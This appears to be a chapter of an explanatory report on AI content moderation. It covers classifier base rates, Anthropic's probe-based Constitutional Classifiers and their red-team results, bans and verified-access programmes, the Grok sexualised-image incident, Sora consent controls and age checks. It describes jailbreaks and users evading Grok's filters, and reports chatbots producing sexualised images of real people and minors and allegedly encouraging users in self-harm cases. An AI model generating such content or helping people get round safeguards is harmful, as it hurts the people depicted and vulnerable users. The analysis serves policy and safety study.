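Recall is hard to measure in real use because nobody knows which violations a classifier missed. In the example, the initial check misses 5,000 violations, or about one in every 200,000 messages it doesn't flag, so reviewers would have to read around 2 million unflagged messages to find ten. Providers therefore estimate recall mostly from test sets and red teaming, and the estimate can be too high if real violations look different from the tests.

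### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As with the Fable 5 classifier, a written constitution defined the prohibited content, and models generated training examples from it. One classifier checked the prompt, and another checked the answer as Claude wrote it.

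The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most prohibited questions in a field. A jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful to someone who needs help with a long project.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system added 23 percent to computing costs and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. At that rate, enforcing one narrow group of rules across a billion requests would produce 3.8 million refusals.

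#### The 2026 design

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found attacks that got past the 2025 design. Some worked because one classifier checked the answers without access to the prompts. The team replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which evaluates each part of the answer together with the prompt. This was safer but cost about 50 percent more to run.

To reduce computation, they put a smaller model in front of it to screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones, about 10 percent of traffic. The small model didn't refuse anything itself, so it could flag many harmless exchanges without annoying anyone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a simple check quickly discarded most of the candidates.

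In the final version, a linear probe does the initial screening. As Claude writes, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. This takes very little extra computation, because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. For one openly available model, the team estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

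Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is hard because the label applies to the whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, but only one may go on to become dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards halfway between safe and dangerous. The team gave most weight to the parts with the highest harm scores, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training so that one odd word would not raise an alarm.

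If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This combination worked better than two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. The probe's scores were less correlated with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe could often correct the separate classifier's mistakes. This is why independence mattered in the earlier calculation. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

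#### Results

For each version, red teamers tried to get answers to eight prohibited questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares the versions, with the cost of the older design set at 100.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
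|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is the clearest success. The final version adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running Claude, down from about 23 percent with the older design.

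Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of 2025, but a later build of the older design had already reached 0.073 percent, so the improvement is smaller than their comparison suggests. The final version also refuses slightly more requests than the two intermediate ones. It still refuses only one request in 2,000, which most users would never notice. But if real attempts to build such weapons are as rare as one in a million requests, nearly all of those refusals are false positives. Refusals would also add up if a provider needed many such classifiers. Twenty of them, each refusing a different 0.05 percent of requests, would together refuse 1 percent.

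The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack drew detailed enough answers to all eight questions. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, with a roughly one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. The test therefore does not firmly establish that the final version is safer than the older one, and it provides almost no evidence on whether the final version is safer than the intermediate ones.

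Paid testers may also miss what a more determined attacker would find. They found no universal jailbreak for the version with the small model, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. However, attacks can make the model less useful. Two that the team studied reduced a Claude model's score on a hard science test from 74.2 percent to 49 percent in one case and 32.3 percent in the other, so an attacker who gets an answer may get a bad one. The difference between the two scores suggests that some attacks reduce the model's performance much less than others.

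### What happens after a flag

A provider can answer some flagged requests instead of refusing them. Anthropic can steer Claude's answer by adding instructions during the conversation. If a classifier flags a request as possible spam, for example, Anthropic might instruct Claude to help with an ordinary newsletter but not to disguise the sender. An innocent user may hardly notice the added instructions.

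Another option is to send the request to a less capable model. When the biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 answers instead. A student who asks about cell division still gets a good answer, and someone with bad intentions gets less help than Fable 5 could give. OpenAI also reroutes some cybersecurity requests to a fallback model and slows or blocks others.

Account enforcement is more serious and requires much better evidence. With the 9 percent precision of the initial check above, a provider that closed an account after every flag would punish about ten innocent users for each guilty one. The same precision would be acceptable for adding a line of instructions. Repeated flags on one account are better evidence than a single flag, but they are not independent, since a toxicologist may set off the same classifier every day in the course of legitimate work.

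#### Bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts.

The number of bans includes accounts that misused Claude, broke the terms of service, or came from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. One person with a script can also open thousands of accounts, so the number of bans does not equal the number of people who misused Claude. The nearly eightfold increase could reflect more misuse, more fake accounts, more users or better detection, and the totals do not separate these.

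About 11 percent of appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all bans, because people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than someone running a thousand fake accounts. Some innocent people also give up, and Anthropic judges the appeals itself, so the 42,000 overturned bans are best treated as a minimum count of mistaken bans. They equal only about 0.4 percent of the accounts banned in the period, but that is still more than 230 people or businesses a day who lost access and later got it back.

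A user appeals by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* adds that people banned for breaking the usage policy can still export their data, at least on the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. That makes a mistaken ban less harmful, especially for someone with months of work in their conversations.

### What users are told and what they experience

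Gao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied moderation from the user's side in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025). They examined the policies of 14 online tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They collected the policies from 51 web pages in late 2024, and at least two researchers coded every document.

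The rules were fairly complete. All 14 tools prohibited users from bypassing their restrictions, and all except NovelAI, a story-writing tool, covered harmful content, violations of other people's rights, misleading content, and sexual or violent material. But the rules were scattered across terms of service, usage policies and help pages, and they often didn't make clear whether "content" meant the user's prompt, the tool's output or both.

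The policies were much vaguer about enforcement. Seven tools mentioned automated detection and five mentioned human review. Twelve made the user ultimately responsible for what the tool produced. This is a little harsh because users can't fully predict the output. For example, someone who asks for a picture of a beach party may get more nudity than they wanted.

Only five of the 14 clearly explained how to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals concerned account restrictions. Users usually had no way to challenge the blocking of a prompt. The image tool DreamStudio advised users unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt. That is often the quickest solution for the user, but the provider gets no report of the mistake and no new example for improving its classifier.

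For the other half of the study, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums for posts containing words such as "ban", "censor" and "filter". They collected 5,185 posts and removed the irrelevant ones by hand, which left 1,123 posts with more than 33,000 comments. They analysed some of these, concentrating on creative tasks such as writing fiction or making art.

Users' examples showed that moderation widely succeeded in blocking malicious requests. But users also described unjustified blocks and poor support afterwards, which they said limited their creative work. This fits the base-rate calculation, since a system can catch most violations even when most of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong.

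The Reddit posts can't show how common such failures are, because people rarely post when a filter allows a harmless request and the search terms favoured complaints. The posts are better evidence of what goes wrong when moderation fails. A user who gets a refusal with no explanation doesn't know whether to reword the request, appeal or stop, and may worry about losing their account if they try again.

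The policies have also changed since 2024. Google and Anthropic, for example, now publicly describe their appeals processes. But these appeals are for bans, so they still don't help a novelist whose murder scene keeps triggering a filter.

### Verified access for security and biology

Verified access is meant to address false positives that a better classifier could not fix, because the legitimate request reads exactly like an attacker's. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that in such cases a system that examines only content will either block legitimate users or help malicious ones. It proposes detecting these ambiguous requests and then considering who is asking.

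The base-rate calculation supports looser settings for verified security testers. They often request attack code, and criminals should be rare among them, so a classifier set for the general public would wrongly flag an unusually large number of their requests. Looser settings prevent many of these false positives and should add comparatively little misuse, provided the verification works.

#### Security professionals

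Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels, one of which, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Organisations can apply, and so can individuals with a paid plan, including independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. An individual must show a government photo ID and describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

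Red Team Access also permits authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and each may give access to up to 75 people. A company's own testing team must document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. A testing firm can qualify if it has a recognised accreditation or was recently credited with finding a flaw recorded in the CVE catalogue, a public list of known software weaknesses.

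Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews applications for access together with the US government and allows up to 25 users per organisation.

Members must still follow the usage policy, and Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level. It also normally keeps members' data to look for misuse. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval.

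OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and developing exploits. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, subscribe to a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. The key is a sensible requirement because a verified account would be valuable to a thief.

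The level determines which models become more permissive. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but only Red users get fewer refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher can therefore use the newest models only with standard safeguards. Anthropic offers its Mythos models to individuals at the defensive level, but not for offensive work.

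Neither company can be sure that an approved person is honest or will stay honest. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect verification to prevent all misuse and uses it alongside other safeguards.

#### Biologists

OpenAI's access for biologists is narrower. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits the programme to vetted organisations whose proposed research fits their institutional mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health and analysis of biological data. OpenAI asks customers to confirm that they have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

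OpenAI also has a specialised life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, with its own application. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to sponsor access for trusted developers who build defences against biological threats.

Anthropic took longer to open its strongest models to this group. After the August update, Fable 5 still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company was working with the US government on access to its Mythos-class models for life scientists. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, but Anthropic does not name Fable among them.

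#### Does verification favour established institutions?

One objection to these programmes is that they give the most useful tools to people who already have a respected employer. Under Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access, for example, a testing firm can qualify with one recent credit in the CVE catalogue, but a freelancer with twenty credits can't apply. A small firm without such proof needs a business registration at least one year old and two testers with professional certificates, which excludes a talented pair who started their company last month.

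A retired virologist or a member of a community laboratory can join OpenAI's biology programme only if a qualifying organisation applies for them. Access can also depend on location, since Daybreak isn't available in every region.

Individuals may also find it harder to correct a mistake. In August 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts after fixing a technical error in its verification process. It invited them to verify again, but according to its help page at the time, verification allowed no retries or appeals. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reported losing access after more than a month because of the error, then failing the new check. Support staff said they could not change the result. By November OpenAI offered some applicants another attempt, although support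 staff still couldn't override a decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

However, there are good reasons to ask applicants for an institutional affiliation. A photo ID shows who someone is but not what they intend to do, while an employer can supervise the work, investigate a complaint and lose its own access if it ignores one. Institutions are also harder to fake than email addresses. These advantages depend on real supervision, so OpenAI learns more from its questions about internal controls than from the applicant's prestige.

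Established organisations aren't guaranteed approval either. In an October 2026 version of its programme page, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. It also considered whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access.

Both companies have tried to reach smaller applicants. Nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can request subsidised access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Subsidies help people who can't afford the service, but not those who fail the eligibility rules.

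The objection is therefore strongest for offensive security work, where individuals can often prove their skill and good conduct with a years-long record of reporting flaws responsibly and publishing them. Anthropic already accepts that kind of evidence from firms and could accept it from individuals, perhaps with closer monitoring. The case for requiring applicants to belong to an institution is stronger in biology, because the worst misuse could kill far more people and a lone applicant has fewer ways to show that anyone supervises the work.

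## Grok: sexualised images of real people and the question of consent

With verified access, a provider knows who the user is. When a user edits a photograph of someone else, it matters more whether that person consented, and the provider usually can't ask them. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X got the chatbot Grok to make and publish a huge number of sexualised images. Many showed real people who had not consented, and some apparently showed children.

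### What the policy banned and what the product allowed

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", the sexualisation of children and violations of a person's privacy. A fake nude of a colleague clearly broke these rules. Putting the colleague in a tiny bikini was less clear, because the result might not count as pornographic, though it arguably violated their privacy. The rule on children had no such gap. On 2 January 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently in violation of xAI's own policy.

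The most detailed account of the product is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on whether the two companies had broken Canadian privacy law. In March 2025 xAI let users ask @Grok, the chatbot's public account on X, to make images, and about a month later it let them ask for edits. By May reporters had found users asking @Grok to undress women in images. In July xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted. The companies told the Commissioner that they had no process for getting consent from the people in the pictures.

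The separate Grok app and the chatbot tab inside X kept results private unless the user shared a link, but @Grok replied in public. A stranger could reply to a woman's holiday photo with a one-line request, and the altered version would appear under her post. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that abusers previously had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the fake in private and then publish it elsewhere. On X, a single reply replaced all these steps. Each result probably also advertised the feature, since everyone reading the thread could see that the request had worked.

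Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it, about 14 times as many.

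### How many images were sexualised

Several groups tried to count the images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) came out on 5 January. Two days later Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. Conger and colleagues published their newspaper's estimate alongside one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse.

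| Estimate | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed someone apparently 18 or younger |
| Oh | Those @Grok posted in 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or nudifying |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
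| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million; about 23,000 of these showed children |

The totals are roughly consistent. Oh's rate would produce about 1.4 million images in nine days, not far below the newspaper's 1.8 million. The CCDH's figure is higher partly because it also includes men and children and covers two more days. The CCDH also used a broad definition that included anyone in underwear or swimwear.

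These figures do not show how many people Grok undressed without consent. The CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or original photos, or determined whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its figure of 3 million could therefore include images of invented people, or of users who asked Grok to edit their own photos. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada repeated the figure as 3 million sexualised "deepfakes", a description that goes beyond the data, although the Commissioner took no position on the exact number.

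The estimate for children is the least certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled up. Sampling error alone would allow a total of about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end would mean well over 1,000 images a day. Mistakes about age could matter more than sampling error, since nobody knew how old the people in the pictures were. AI Forensics' 2 percent isn't comparable, because it covers everyone who looked 18 or younger, whether or not the image was sexualised, and a Google model judged the ages.

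Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, "literally zero". This does not contradict the estimates, which also count images of children in underwear or swimwear, but people were asking about much more than nudity.

### The restrictions, in order

X told the Commissioner that it started its crisis protocol on 28 December and began searching for prohibited images. X and xAI then took more than ten days to introduce the main technical limits, and the Commissioner considered this too slow.

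From 8 January, only paying subscribers could generate images through @Grok. xAI told the Commissioner that it had also blocked @Grok from producing sexualised deepfakes that day. But X did not announce a block on editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" until 14 January, so the earlier block presumably did less or worked badly. According to DW, the new block applied to paying subscribers too.

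According to Gizmodo, X argued that the subscription requirement would add a layer of protection. Payment makes an abuser easier to identify, but it also makes the feature a product the company sells, and it does nothing for the person in the picture if the abuser is willing to pay.

In its 14 January announcement, X also said it would block images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", both in the Grok tab and through @Grok. If the block depends on the law where the user is, rather than where the victim is, someone in a country without such a law could still alter a photo of a woman in Manchester, and her friends could see the result on X.

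Later tests found gaps in nearly every limit:

- On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures with the edit button.
- That day 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.
- A week later Conger and colleagues reported that @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits instead. The app and website still made sexual content in private, although xAI told the Commissioner that it had extended its block to them on 14 January.
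- In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that found such images still on Grok's own platform.

The limits had a large effect. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in close to 10 percent of the images it sampled on 13 and 14 January, down from 53 percent. Most of that fall came before the wider block, so the subscription requirement and whatever xAI changed on 8 January probably caused much of it. X later told the Commissioner that violations involving unwanted sexual content had fallen by about half, but it didn't give the starting number, so the number remaining could still be very large.

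#### What continued in February and March

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology provide the best evidence on what remained. They collected about 2 million public conversations with @Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined 50,041 in which Grok made an image. A model flagged 2,643 in which the user seemed to request a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, about 3 percent of the image conversations.

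The difference between that 3 percent and the CCDH's 65 percent doesn't measure progress, because the Delft team counted only explicit requests involving real people, while the CCDH counted any image that looked sexual. The Delft team also could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of them for breaking its rules.

A ban on bikinis was too narrow because users also asked Grok to open a shirt, shorten a hem, make a dress transparent or change a pose, often over several turns. Only about 5 percent of the confirmed conversations involved swimwear, perhaps because X had blocked the obvious wording by then. A classifier that reads each request separately could easily allow "make the fabric thinner", so it needs to compare the finished picture with the original photo.

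About 81 percent of the targets appeared to be women. The team's model classified 23 percent as private individuals, but it assigned people's public roles correctly only about half the time, so that figure is rough.

Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56 percent. Account enforcement should handle this pattern well. X says it suspended users for repeated or egregious violations, and xAI went further in July by suing a user. But the requests were public and @Grok had answered every one, so the company could have found the nine accounts without a sophisticated investigation.

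### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits

Three Asian governments acted fastest by blocking Grok altogether. Regulators elsewhere opened investigations, most of which take far longer.

| Authority | Action in early 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January |
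| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Restored access on 21 January |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Published an update in October |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Opened complaints against X and xAI on 15 January | Found against both in June; matter unresolved |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X in January | Still open on 3 December |
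| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices on 3 February | Continued after Musk missed a hearing on 20 April |

Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after the companies added or promised safeguards. X made its announcement on 14 January, four days after the first block, two days after Ofcom opened its case and the same day California's attorney general announced another, so it is hard to say which pressure worked. The blocks were crude, since they also cut off everyone who used Grok for homework or translation, but they gave the companies an immediate reason to act, which a year-long investigation does not.

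Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's January measures but kept its investigation open to establish what had gone wrong. Under British law, Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one.

The EU case tests the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had produced three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could keep its riskiest feature out of the assessment by assigning it to a sister company.

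Canada's case dealt with consent in the most detail. X and xAI argued that users bear the main responsibility because they decide what happens to the photo when they type the prompt. The Commissioner rejected this argument because the companies built, hosted and profited from the tool. The Commissioner concluded that the companies needed express consent from the people in the pictures, and that a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate.

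The companies disagreed with the findings and said they were taking all reasonable steps. They refused the Commissioner's recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine until they could prove that its safeguards worked, but accepted the others, including annual outside audits, and promised quarterly reports with statistics. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026) noted that the Commissioner cannot compel the companies to comply or impose a penalty. Whether they keep these commitments therefore depends on their willingness to do so.

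Victims and public bodies have also gone to court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over sexualised images made from her photos. Three teenagers from Tennessee and the city of Baltimore sued in March, and the British MP Jess Asato followed in June. In the Netherlands, the group Offlimits (2026) served a writ on xAI and X in February. These cases concern who is responsible for an image that a user requested and a company's model made. xAI's suit against its own user is based on the user being responsible.

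The company, now called SpaceXSI, has made its rule explicit. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other edit that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* first recorded the clause on 12 July, about six months after the worst of the misuse. Legislators have also written bans on tools that make such images.

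### Sora 2 and consent in advance

OpenAI had faced the same problem three months before the surge on X and had taken the opposite approach, asking for consent first. On 30 September 2025 it released Sora 2, a model that makes video with sound, and a social app for sharing the results. At launch the app did not let users upload photos of real people to animate. To appear in videos, a person had to record a short clip of their face and voice, which OpenAI used to check their identity and copy their likeness. They could then choose who could use this "cameo", withdraw permission later and delete any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft.

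Grok let anyone edit a stranger's photo unless a filter blocked the request, whereas Sora blocked depictions of living people who had not opted in. A filter failure on Grok therefore exposed almost everyone with a picture on X to abuse. On Sora, an abuser generally had to defeat the identity check or find a way to describe someone whose likeness the model had already learned.

Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, said it had fooled OpenAI's identity check within a day by using public footage of well-known people. The actor Bryan Cranston's likeness appeared in videos although he had never opted in. On 20 October OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

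OpenAI's consent safeguards had a larger gap for dead people, because the company had allowed videos of historical figures, who could not consent by recording a cameo. Users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI paused depictions of him on 16 October at his estate's request. It also let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask it to stop depicting them. Because depictions were allowed until someone objected, a family had to discover the videos before it could ask OpenAI to stop them.

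Permission to use someone's face also doesn't cover every scene. A user who opened their cameo to everyone might be happy to appear riding a dragon but not endorsing a politician. Within days of the launch, OpenAI let people add written restrictions, such as no political videos, though the model had to interpret them correctly.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app. The decision seems to have had more to do with computing costs and other priorities than with the use of people's likenesses, so it isn't evidence that consent checks were unworkable. The app also didn't run long enough to show how well those checks would have withstood years of determined abuse.

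### What a review before launch could have caught

xAI did assess privacy risks before the surge, but it assessed Grok generally and not the @Grok account. It explained to the Commissioner that the account involved no new processing of data, only another way to reach existing features. That is true of the model and quite wrong about the product, because a private picture and a public reply to the victim harm her very differently. Google's practice of reviewing each application separately from its model exists for this kind of case.

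The assessment was also wrong about who was likely to misuse Grok. It covered bad actors who might make sexual images for blackmail, and relied partly on limits on use without logging in. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk given the existing safeguards, and did not address the possibility that huge numbers of logged-in users might do it openly for fun. X's own assessment covered an older image model, and X did not update it to include Grok Imagine until March 2026.

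A basic test would have exposed the problem. Testers could have taken photos of 100 adult volunteers, asked @Grok to put each in a bikini, then in transparent clothing, and counted how often it complied. They could have repeated this with slang, since the companies later blamed "adversarial users" who typed innocent words such as "floss" to get around the filters. Reports of undressing requests from May 2025 already gave them examples to try. But xAI may not have had enough people to run such tests. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle.

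Most of the damage followed from decisions to put an edit button on other people's photos, publish the results by default, and give the person in the photo no way to refuse. Better rules would have helped a little. "Pornographic" is a poor definition to train a classifier on if the company also wants to stop bikini edits, and the 2026 wording is much clearer. But the rule against sexualising children was already clear, and @Grok still produced images that violated it.

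The Commissioner accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a general-purpose platform. A provider can avoid these checks by refusing all sexualised edits of real people, as the 2026 policy now requires. This would block some people who want such pictures of themselves, but probably not many. Of the 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, only 57 came from users who presented themselves as the person in the photo.

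## Users under 18: age checks and stricter defaults

A ban on sexualised edits of real people can apply to every user, but some rules need to differ by age. Suppose a 35-year-old novelist and a 14-year-old both ask a chatbot to play a jealous lover. Allowing this for everyone gives the 14-year-old a simulated romance, while forbidding it for everyone denies the novelist a harmless tool. A strict diet plan raises the same problem, because it may suit an adult and harm a growing child. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) justifies separate defaults by citing differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses and respond to their peers.

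ChatGPT has about 100 million users under 18 each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

### What the policies require

OpenAI forbids anyone to use its services to show minors graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content, to encourage them to diet or exercise in unhealthy ways, or to shame their bodies. It also bans sexual or violent roleplay involving minors, and promoting dangerous challenges or age-restricted goods to them. Most of these bans were already in the 2025 policy.

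Google's one-page policy covers users of all ages, but the company has further rules for minors. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* mentions limits on content that promotes disordered eating or dangerous exercise. Google also bars its models from claiming sentience, simulating romance or playing harmful characters with young users.

Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction", so its rules against sexualising minors cover a 17-year-old even in a country where the age of consent is 16. With a single age limit, Anthropic doesn't have to work out which country's law applies to each conversation, and users can't use a lower local age as an excuse. Its terms of service separately set who may use Claude, and in 2025 they required users to be at least 18. Businesses that build products for minors on Claude must follow additional guidelines.

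### The lawsuits and hearings before the changes

In 2024 a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI for wrongful death. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into an abusive relationship that led to his suicide, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The following year the parents of teenager Adam Raine sued OpenAI, blaming his suicide on ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users and on lax safety policies. OpenAI denied wrongdoing, according to worlab's *OpenAIs new open-source prompts take aim at sexual content for teens* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was looking into how AI companies protect children, according to Knutsson's *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens*.

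On 16 September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to put "safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". He said OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to flirt with minors and would add protections to discussions of suicide (Brandom (2025), in *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*). The promise coincided with a Senate hearing on chatbots at which Adam Raine's father was due to testify, according to All Global News' article of the same title. OpenAI introduced parental controls later that month. The timing suggests that public pressure at least sped up these changes, but it is not evidence for or against the allegations.

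By October 2026, OpenAI faced at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had fed users' delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide, according to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. A new suit against Google in November claims that its search engine's AI Mode talked to teenagers about suicide without warning their parents.

### Ways to learn a user's age

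Better Internet for Kids (2026), a publication on an EU website, distinguishes between declaring, predicting and verifying age. With declaration, a user types in a date of birth. This costs almost nothing and reveals little about the user, but a 12-year-old can get past it by entering an earlier birth year.

Age prediction uses a person's behaviour to guess their age. Honest users don't have to do anything, but the provider has to analyse how they use the product.

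Age verification usually requires an identity document, sometimes with a selfie to show that the document belongs to the user. It is the most exact method, but it excludes people without papers and requires the company to handle very sensitive images. Software can instead estimate age from a face alone, without a document. Faces change little between 17 and 18, so the software is probably much better at telling a 12-year-old from a 40-year-old than a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A provider can therefore accept only faces that look well over 18 and ask everyone else for a document, which mostly inconveniences young adults.

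Companies combine these methods. Google first tested its own age-estimation model in the United States and began to extend it to Canada in September 2026 (Blake (2026), in *Google Starts Using AI in Canada to Flag Under-18 Accounts*).

### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI launched age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. The model's prediction is based on how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, the general topics they discuss and the age they gave. If the prediction is uncertain or there is too little information, OpenAI applies the teenage version. OpenAI can also switch an account to that version later, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth.

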